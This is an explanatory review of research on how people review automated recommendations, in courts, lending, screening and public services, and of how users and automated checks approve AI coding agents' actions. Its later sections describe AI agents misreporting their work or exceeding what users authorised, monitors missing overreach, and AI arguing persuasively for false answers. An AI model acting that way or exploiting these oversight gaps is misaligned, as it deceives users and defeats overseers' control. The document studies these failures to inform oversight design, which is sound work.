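In the medical experiments, doctors accepted most of the wrong advice in some conditions, whereas researchers in courts found a moderate influence on decisions and no measurable change in mistakes. Part of this difference comes from how the studies measured mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues reported radiologists' accuracy separately for the mammograms with wrong suggestions. Ben-Michael and colleagues measured the change in mistakes across all cases, including the majority in which the judge and the PSA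 would have agreed anyway. If researchers had averaged the radiologists' results across all mammograms, at the error rate of an ordinary hospital system, most of the harm would not have been visible there either.

The tools were also weak. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA. Given one person who went on to misbehave and one who didn't, such tools rate the first as riskier about 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Most are simple statistical checklists, not modern machine learning. Judges had good reason to give them limited weight, so we can learn little from the court studies about how judges would treat an AI that was nearly always right. Judges could also see the PSA's inputs, and it was simple enough to check by hand, unlike an AI that writes a persuasive argument.

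Experience on the bench probably helps less than one might expect. Experienced judges still anchored on irrelevant numbers in hypothetical cases. Experience with a particular tool may matter more, which fits the tool's fading influence in Virginia.

Real judges, unlike the crowd workers in Green and Chen's experiment, also have information that isn't in the tool, which is a good reason to give it less weight. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Utah's judges worked from paper files with no hearing, and the PSA removed no more of their disagreement than it did in Dane County, where lawyers could argue in person.

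Courts differ from laboratories most clearly in accountability, because nobody blames a crowd worker if an imaginary defendant commits a crime. Real responsibility may make people more independent, but if Albright is right that recommendations give judges cover, it can also make judges follow a recommendation they would have ignored in an experiment. The effect may depend on what is recommended. A judge who wants to avoid blame needs little cover for a harsh decision, because nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done. A recommendation to release protects the judge from blame for the one mistake the public can see, which is releasing someone who then commits a crime. That may be why Utah's judges changed their decisions only when the PSA recommended release, although judges in Dane County changed theirs in both directions.

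## Field evidence from lending, medicine and public services

Lenders eventually learn whether the borrowers they approved repay, so a study of lending can check whether overrides turned out well. Like a study of bail, though, it can't check refusals, because nobody knows whether a refused borrower would have repaid.

### Lenders with a slider

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested what happens when lenders get more freedom to depart from a machine's proposal. The 428 lenders were companies that let business customers pay later for goods. A credit information firm gave them a risk score and a recommended credit line for each customer, based on a neural network's analysis of payment records and other data. In December 2018, a random half of the lenders also got a slider. It started at the recommended credit line and came with an invitation to move it up or down to reflect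 their expertise and private information.

Over the study period, from October 2018 to February 2019, the amount lent differed from the recommended line by 62% on average. The slider widened this gap by 18% compared with lenders who didn't have it. Lenders with the slider made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases. They moved money towards customers the machine rated as riskier, but didn't lend more in total.

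Repayment nevertheless improved. The share of lending that went from current to overdue within a month fell by 13% more for lenders with the slider than for those without. The improvement came mainly from lending to private companies with no social media accounts, about which the machine probably had the least information. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones with social media accounts.

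When several suppliers competed for the same customer, lenders with the slider had more late payments. But their total orders also grew faster, so they may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. Measuring only late payments would make those overrides look like mistakes.

The experiment covers only two months of repayments. It also can't show how strongly the recommendations influenced lenders, because both groups saw them. It does suggest that lenders had useful knowledge they hadn't been acting on, perhaps partly because of paperwork. Most of the lenders Costello and colleagues spoke to used the firm's credit report to document their loan approvals, and some needed a senior manager's consent to depart from it. Moving the slider changed the figure in the report itself, so lenders could follow their own judgement and still have a report that matched it. As with the Kentucky judges,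 it may have mattered who would appear responsible for the decision.

### Overriding towards yes and towards no

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese company whose AI recommends whether to approve a small-business loan and on what terms. A loan officer then interviews the applicant for about half an hour and makes the decision. The officers were much more generous than the AI:

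| Average per approved loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| Profit (yuan; hypothetical for the AI) | 12,109 | 13,153 |

Of the 18,490 approved loans, 61% went to applicants whom the AI had recommended refusing. This figure doesn't measure how often officers overrode the AI, because the company may not keep records of rejected applications. For example, if the AI recommended approving 39 applicants and refusing 305, the officers might approve all 39 in the first group and 61 in the second. Then 61% of the approved loans would go against the AI's advice, although the officers had agreed with it in 82% of cases.

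The officers' higher profit is also less impressive than it looks, because larger loans earn more interest. As a share of the money borrowed, their average advantage was only about 0.2%, and they did worse than the AI's terms on about 43% of the loans. Chen and colleagues also had to guess what the AI would have earned. When the AI would have refused an applicant, they assume the company would have lent the money at an average interest rate to someone else who was just as likely to default. The AI therefore gets little credit for spotting bad borrowers, which may make the officers look better by comparison.

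Comparing officers' decisions is more informative. Officers added more value when their notes mentioned information the AI didn't have, such as a borrower's children being willing to help with repayments. They added less when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or when they came from the same home town as the borrower. A shared home town reduced profit by about 1% of the amount borrowed, several times the officers' average advantage.

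*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) examined nearly 9 million American mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019 that lenders had run through automated underwriting systems. These systems recommend whether a loan qualifies for a government-backed programme, but the lender decides whether to approve it. Lenders refused applicants of every racial group more often than the systems recommended.

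Lenders sometimes had good reasons to refuse applicants, such as income they couldn't verify or a house that turned out to be worth less than expected. Stricter lenders' loans also tended to perform better than borrowers' recorded details would predict, which suggests that at least some of the extra caution was useful. But Black applicants were 2 percentage points more likely to be refused than white applicants with similar recorded risks and the same automated recommendation. Bhutta and colleagues attribute at least part of that gap to risks missing from their data.

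The difference between the two countries probably has more to do with incentives than with how people respond to machines. The Chinese officers were under pressure to approve loans, while American lenders may worry about having to take back a government-backed loan that goes bad. Both groups saw a recommendation first but still departed from it in the direction that suited them.

Other studies suggest that human discretion can be expensive. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on car loans in which an algorithm made 10.2% more profit than human underwriters, with 6.8% fewer defaults. The underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complicated ones. The experiment compared underwriters with the algorithm, so it doesn't show how well they would have done with its advice.

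Reynal-Querol and Montalvo, in *Gender and Credit Risk*, studied nearly half a million loans at a bank where a system gave loan officers recommendations. Female officers followed the recommendations more often than male officers, and their loans had about 15% less delinquency among borrowers with the same risk score. Following the recommendations may have helped, but the women may also have been better at other parts of the job.

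### Deciding before the score arrives

If a score pulls people's decisions towards it, those who decide before seeing it should sometimes change their minds afterwards. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) tested this at a Colombian bank that makes small business loans. A committee that included the branch manager and the loan officer who had visited the borrower discussed each application for about five minutes. If the members couldn't decide, they sent it to a regional manager or asked for more information.

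The researchers randomly assigned about 1,400 applications to three groups. For one group, the committee never saw a credit score. For another, it saw the score at the start. For the third, it made a provisional decision first, knowing it would see the score immediately afterwards.

Committees without scores failed to reach a decision on 11% of applications. Committees with scores failed 4.6 percentage points less often and spent about 16% longer on each application. In the third group, roughly three-quarters of the extra decisions came before the committee saw the score, so merely expecting it seems to have made people more willing to decide. They almost never changed their decisions after seeing it, and committees that saw the score at the start made loans of similar size and quality.

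This appears to be evidence against a strong pull, from a real bank lending real money, but there are other possible explanations. The score used only information already in the file, and by the third month committees reached decisions just as often without it, apparently because they had learned to predict it. People may also stick to an answer once they have given it. The score also estimated the risk of default rather than proposing a loan amount, so it gave the committee no obvious figure to anchor on. The Kentucky judges also responded much more to a new recommendation than to a risk level they already knew.

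The effect on repayment is uncertain. Branches in the trial had a default rate 1.2 percentage points lower than similar branches outside it, against a typical rate of 9.5%. This was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually require. Within the trial branches, default rates did not clearly differ between applications with and without scores.

### Disagreeing in the right cases

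Green and Chen's crowd workers and the lung pathologists would have done better by copying their models. But in a field experiment on loan applications, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, found that people and an algorithm together can beat the algorithm alone. They varied how much information the human evaluators had and whether the evaluators could see the algorithm's reasons.

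In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026), Lu said that following the algorithm was usually sensible. The gains came from a small number of overrides, and evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse. Evaluators did best when they disagreed with the algorithm because its output seemed contradictory. In a hypothetical case, it might recommend refusing a loan but list the applicant's steady income and clean repayment record as the main factors.

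Showing the reasons didn't make evaluators override much more often, but it helped them choose better cases to override. They wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. A bank that tracked only its override rate might have concluded that the explanations were useless.

This safeguard works only when the algorithm's reasons contradict its recommendation. A model steering evaluators toward refusing a particular loan could presumably give reasons consistent with refusal, and an evaluator who had learned to look for contradictions would find none.

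### When the score is the decision

Most bank customers never reach a reviewer who could spot a contradiction. In consumer lending, according to HIIG, a German institute for internet research, software immediately approves or rejects clear cases and escalates only unclear ones to a risk analyst. The bank may also have bought the score from another company, which raises the question of who made the decision.

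The Court of Justice of the European Union answered part of this question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the personal data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her her credit score and outlined its method but refused to reveal which factors it used and how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

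Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it significantly affects them, with exceptions such as when national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its score, and the lender couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

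The Court closed the gap by holding that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's observation that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". According to SCL's *CJEU rules that two data processing practices by credit information agencies*, the Court left German judges to decide whether German law provides a valid exception.

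In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Court looked at real authority as well as formal authority, so a lender can't avoid Article 22 just by keeping the right to reject the score. But "strongly" is hard to measure. A lender might have refused nearly everyone with a poor score even without seeing it, because the same missed payments would have worried a person. The Kentucky recommendation reversed about a fifth of the decisions that would have gone against it, and it isn't obvious whether that much influence would count as "strongly".

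The EU's AI Act tries to make human review more effective. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Systems that assess a person's creditworthiness are high-risk. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

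Experiments suggest that awareness is a weak protection, since lawyers who dismissed the dice as irrelevant and doctors who had trained in AI were still swayed. A provider could satisfy the wording of Article 14 with a warning and a reject button and still not know what share of wrong proposals reviewers catch.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that AI-supported review can work in routine practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to mammography screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI, software first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read most of them, two read those with the highest scores, and the software marked suspicious areas for them to check.

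Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reported that screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the other group (5.0 per 1,000). False-alarm rates were almost the same (1.5% and 1.4%), and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily good, because some would never have caused harm. A better test is the number of cancers found between screenings, since these include those radiologists missed. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Lancet*, reported 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, which was enough to show that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure.

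These results are compatible with the British experiment, in which readers using AI missed many cancers that they could find without it. MASAI measured the programme's total performance, whereas the British researchers deliberately chose cancers that the AI had missed. The Swedish AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening. The AI may have helped radiologists find 76 extra cancers without causing them to miss any, or it may have helped them find 100 and led them to miss 24 they would have found without it. The trial can't show which happened, because nobody read the same mammograms both with and without AI.

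MASAI also changed several things at once, including the number of radiologists who read each image. Its results are strong evidence for that combination of changes with that software. The trial included no planted errors, so it can't be used to estimate how often the radiologists catch errors, or to predict what would happen if the software got worse without anyone noticing.

### Police, job centres and an insurer

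In some public services, staff rarely override the software's proposal. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software proposes a risk level that helps determine how much protection the woman gets. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the proposed level in about 95% of cases.

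Poland used a questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could receive. Job centre counsellors could change the result, but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015). AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, has listed lack of time, fear of supervisors and belief in the system's objectivity as possible reasons. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

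These figures may well reflect some automation bias, but they also depend on the rules and design of each system. Spanish officers could raise VioGén's risk level but not lower it, so an officer who thought a score was too high could not override it. In both countries the official typed in the answers. A counsellor who disagreed with a profile could have changed an answer until the software produced a different one, and the case would still have been recorded as agreement. Disagreeing sometimes also takes extra effort, which lowers the rate of disagreement regardless of what the reviewer thinks.

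Even an accurate count of overrides doesn't show whether they were correct. Suppose two police forces each change 5 risk levels in 100. In the first, the software was wrong 5 times and officers corrected every mistake. In the second, it was wrong 20 times, and officers corrected 1 mistake and changed 4 levels that were right.

The New York Times reported in 2024 that in a review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk. The software and the officers together missed many women in great danger, but we can't tell from this figure how many of those ratings a careful officer would have corrected. Killings are rare and most women received low ratings, so even a fairly good system would give low ratings to some women who were later killed.

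The time reviewers spend on each case can be more revealing than their override rate. In 2023 ProPublica reported on a system at the American health insurer Cigna that flagged claims where the treatment didn't match the company's list for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed off the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

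Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so that figure is much better evidence that files went unread than a high agreement rate would be. It doesn't prove that the denials were wrong, since a simple matching rule might usually be right. Cigna disputed the reporting, saying that the system used simple sorting technology, not AI, and reviewed claims only after patients had received treatment.

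### A fault in a child-welfare tool

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an accident let researchers study something closer to a planted error in a real public service. When someone phones the county to report possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to open an investigation. The worker sees a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from the county's records about the family. At very high scores, an investigation is the default, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to override it.

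For a time after the tool's launch, a technical fault miscalculated some of its inputs, so workers saw wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

Researchers couldn't have learned this from ordinary records, which contain only the score the worker saw. If the worker decides not to investigate, the county may never find out whether the child was in danger. Here the researchers knew which scores were wrong without waiting for an outcome. The wrong scores came from a software fault, whereas a working model's mistakes tend to fall on cases that people also find hard.

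The result is good evidence that the workers weren't simply obeying the tool. It is weaker evidence that they could tell when it was wrong. Suppose that workers who never saw a score would agree with 75% of the correct scores and 50% of the wrong ones, because they know something about each family. Now suppose that seeing any score, right or wrong, removes a fifth of their disagreement:

| | Agreement without seeing the score | Agreement after seeing it |
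|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | 75% | 80% |
| Wrong scores | 50% | 60% |

Like the real workers, these imaginary workers follow wrong scores less often than correct ones. Yet they cannot detect errors, and the wrong scores have changed 10 in every 100 decisions for the worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that the real workers' decisions changed when the county introduced the tool, so they weren't ignoring it. Although the workers resisted many wrong scores, others may therefore have influenced their decisions, much as arithmetic errors in sentencing guidelines influenced American judges.

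Unlike many reviewers, the call workers could also check the score against other information. They had heard the allegation and could look up the family's history themselves, so they might notice if a score was badly wrong. A reviewer who knows a case only through the AI's own summary would be much less likely to notice the error.

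## What happens when people approve the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, for example by searching files, running commands or filling in web forms. People who use an agent often have little information about what it is doing beyond its own description. Most research on how people review agents concerns coding agents, which write and change software. The largest datasets come from Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic.

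### Commands, plans and finished work

Suppose a developer asks an agent to speed up a website. The agent may first present a plan, such as measuring the slowest pages, storing their results for reuse and running the tests. While it works, it may stop to ask permission to run a single command. At the end it hands over the changed code, which the developer can keep, edit or throw away.

A plan is usually in ordinary language, so the developer can compare it with what they wanted. Commands are often harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files, notes that approval prompts show the command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to the damage in 31 of the reports. In 80, the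 user had let the agent act without asking for approval.

Developers can test finished code, but by then the agent has already acted. Version control, which keeps old copies of the code, makes a bad edit easy to undo, but it can't restore a deleted customer database.

Approving a plan can also determine how much the user sees afterwards. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), accepting a plan switches the permission mode. Some of the options let the agent edit files without asking or leave later decisions to an automated check, so one approval can replace dozens of later requests.

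### Why people reject plans but not commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. Anthropic thinks many users have stopped paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as *approval fatigue*.

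The 39% shows that users push back on some proposals. But the gap between the two figures may have as much to do with what users were asked to approve as with how much attention they paid. A plan often involves choices that depend on the user's preferences, and users may reject one just to ask for a better one. Most commands are harmless, and refusing one slows the work down, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

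People can still change or remove an edit after approving it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 coding sessions in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final saved versions.

The 97% approval rate also leaves out actions that went ahead without a prompt. By June 2026, about 48% of active command-line users had written rules broad enough to let the agent run almost any code without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. These figures are better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate, because those users gave up the chance to review commands they hadn't seen yet.

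### One dangerous command among the routine ones

To test whether people would catch a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the routine one. (Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.)

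Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, a second AI model that decides whether an agent's action may go ahead. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic's figures for the cases where the two disagreed are enough to fill in the rest:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
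| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that it blocked. Having the testers review what the check let through would have raised the total caught from 937 to only 943.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Testers who got through more prompts may have been people who clicked quickly anyway, which could explain part of the decline. But fatigue is also a plausible explanation, and if it is a cause, asking people to approve more actions can make a system less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues.

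Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in a session, and 5 of them, spread evenly, are dangerous. At the testers' rates, a user who had to approve all 500 would catch about 0.3 of the 5 on average. If a filter sent the user only the 20 most suspicious actions, including 4 of the dangerous ones, the user would catch about 0.7. But people don't fully agree on what such a filter should look for. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, their agreement about which were risky was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

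### How far to trust the experiment

Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default for many of its customers, so it had a reason to want human review to look bad. If the planted commands resembled those it had designed the check to block, the 89% overstates how well the check works. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic wrote at the time that the check was "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

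The 13.6% may be too low for real developers, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Approving a dangerous command might even be sensible on a machine that exists only for a study. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 115 software practitioners, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in an isolated environment. But the testers might also have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them.

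Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users had chosen which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

The experiment is evidence of inattention rather than anchoring or manipulation, because testers saw no figure to anchor on and no persuasive case for running the command. The 13.6% figure therefore doesn't measure how people would respond to an agent that argued for a harmful action, as it might if its training had rewarded it for winning approval. But it suggests that a misaligned agent could often get a harmful action approved without arguing for it.

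Anthropic designed the check to limit persuasion by the agent, so it receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. When Anthropic added the explanations and the output of the agent's tools, the check became worse at spotting actions that went too far. Anthropic suspects that a longer record is harder to read and lets the agent's framing influence the decision more.

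### Eighteen prompts in plain language

People caught far more in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Its 113 participants, from outside the software industry, supervised an agent through an imaginary day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven.

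Participants saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and had no other work to do. More than a third of the actions were overreach, which may also have kept people alert. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, 30 of the 34 people in this group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages.

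People in another group first set standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing whether to allow the agent to do these things, forbid them or have it ask each time. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the agent asked about. This group blocked only about 40% of overreach. Later recruits all joined this group, so assignment wasn't fully random, but the result counts against the idea that people will protect themselves if they can write their own rules.

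### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's February 2026 usage study covered millions of interactions with its agents. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. The share was over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users.

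Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. That would be a reasonable way to use limited attention, but the interruption rate doesn't show how many mistakes users catch. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study also compared different people, and users who distrusted the agent may have given up on it before their 750th session.

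Developers describe a similar mixture of trust and caution. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Yet 77% said they looked more closely when a request was to write or delete something or gain extra privileges. In another survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65% of developers wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

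This selective attention works only if people notice which requests are risky. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so developers may overestimate how well they spot risky requests. However, they may be more careful with their own code.

Supervision can work well when people are willing to stop the agent. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. This was often because they ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which also left work unfinished.

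### Plans that look right

A 39% rejection rate suggests that people pay attention to plans, but it doesn't show whether they reject the bad ones. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using agents for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent drafted a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much the user could intervene at each stage.

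Users who got involved could repair flawed plans and fix errors as the agent worked, which improved the results. But involvement took a lot of mental effort, and in some tasks users made the plan worse. It also didn't make their trust in the outcome more accurate, and He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Even people who read a plan carefully may therefore miss a mistake that looks reasonable.

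An agent may not follow its plan, even if the plan is good. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents, 12 of them at the same large technology company. Several treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done and judged the finished code partly by how good the plan had looked. Most of the developers rarely watched the agent while it worked. This saves time, but they could miss an error that the agent introduced after they approved the plan.

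### Finished code with a hidden fault

The developers in those interviews also treated passing tests as proof that code was correct. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people review code when the tests pass but the code is wrong. They gave 36 people six small programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of them, the agent's code had a fault the tests didn't reveal. Participants knew the tests covered only basic functions.

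Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden faults with usable results. In 79% of the cases where they missed a fault, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference, so using agents regularly may not make people better at reviewing them.

When a test failed visibly, participants readily found the problem. The failure may also have made them briefly more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small. The tasks also varied in difficulty, but the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for that.

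People can also mistake a sensible method for a correct result. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 people to judge answers from an agent that searched the web. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps had looked reasonable. For example, an agent might visit the right museum's website and compare the right tickets but use last year's price, and a reviewer who checked only the list of steps would not notice the error.

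Relying on the agent's description is even riskier because agents have misreported their work or read routine instructions as permission for more than the user intended, according to Mitchell et al. and Anthropic. The user may then approve something different from what the agent will do or has already done. Reading the agent's plan, summary and test report doesn't solve this problem, because the agent wrote all three. To check the agent's account, the user needs other evidence, such as the changed files or the results of tests they ran themselves.

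## Experiments in which an AI argues for a wrong answer

A coding agent's plan, summary and test report can mislead a user even when the agent is working as its developers intended. Researchers have also studied how people respond when an AI makes a case for something false. An AI might do this for several reasons, and the reason affects how convincing its argument is and which mistakes the reviewer has to catch. From least to most worrying, the cases are:

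- Honest error: the AI gives the answer it would give anyone, and the answer happens to be wrong.
- One-sided evidence: the AI argues for an answer that someone has assigned to it, and leaves out whatever counts against that answer.
- Training for approval: the AI has learned what people accept, so its mistakes may be unusually hard to spot.
- An aim of its own: the AI can choose when to mislead, and may do so only in the cases that matter to it.

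The doctors in the medical experiments faced honest errors, or planted imitations of them.

### Honest mistakes

Early results were encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues let people chat with an unreliable language model while answering hard questions. The participants did much better than the model alone, and much better than they did without its help.

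In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data and found a less flattering explanation. On questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people gave their own answer when they already knew it and otherwise copied the model. Another possibility is that people asked more about the questions they found hardest.

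That strategy can work very well. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions, and a person knows the answers to 40% and guesses among four options on the rest. Alone, the person gets about 55% right. If the person instead copies the model on the unfamiliar questions, the score rises to 76%, provided the model is equally accurate on familiar and unfamiliar questions. The person then beats the model without having found a mistake by examining its arguments. This lead over the model shrinks as models improve, because people know fewer things that the model doesn't.

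Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own with GPT-4. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right. In the first, 192 people answered questions on which the model was right 75% of the time. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which helped when the model was wrong but produced no overall gain. In the second, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

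### How consultancy and debate work

Researchers who want to study one-sided evidence usually assign the AI an answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced the set-up called consultancy. It works like this:

1. The judge reads a question about a science-fiction story that she hasn't read. She sees two possible answers and says how likely she thinks each one is.
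2. A consultant who has the story argues for one of the answers. Chance decides which, so the consultant argues for the wrong one about half the time.
3. The consultant writes up to 1,500 characters per round, including up to 500 characters of quotations. Software marks the genuine quotations, so the consultant can choose them selectively but can't pass off an invented one as verified.
4. The judge asks questions and updates her probabilities. She can then stop, or pay a small penalty for another round.

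In debate, a second expert argues for the other answer. The two experts write their opening statements without seeing each other's, then take turns. Each gets half as much space as a consultant, so the limit on what the judge reads per round is the same.

The judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. This penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If she stops at once, she scores −1 for giving the right answer 50%, about −0.15 for giving it 90%, and about −3.3 for giving it 10%.

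### Judges' accuracy from 2023 to 2026

Michael and colleagues used human experts, most of them student debaters, and repeated the experiment with GPT-4 in the expert's role. Khan, Hughes and colleagues used similar stories and a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another AI rated most persuasive.

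Two later studies used claims about the real world instead of unfamiliar stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, with GPT-4o as the expert. Half of the judges broadly shared the scientific consensus and half were sceptical of it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for a set of experiments on little-known technologies. Their expert was Claude Opus 4.5, a far more capable model than GPT-4.

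| Experiment | Accuracy before or without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o | 61% (consultancy), 63% (debate) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% (consultancy), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

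Consultancy helped judges in the story experiments but not in the later ones. One likely reason is that judges of the stories started with no information, and even a dishonest consultant had to give them some genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, an expert with the wrong answer could invent a different story to fit it. When they removed the quotation system, AI judges became less accurate in both set-ups.

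Debate did better than consultancy in four of the five rows, but the newest result is weaker than it looks. Carro and colleagues deliberately recruited many people with false beliefs about the technologies, and the debate group's initial accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing, so almost anything that made them doubt their first answers would have tended to raise their accuracy. Judging from the percentages, the groups also had only about 90 and 80 people, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could be due to chance.

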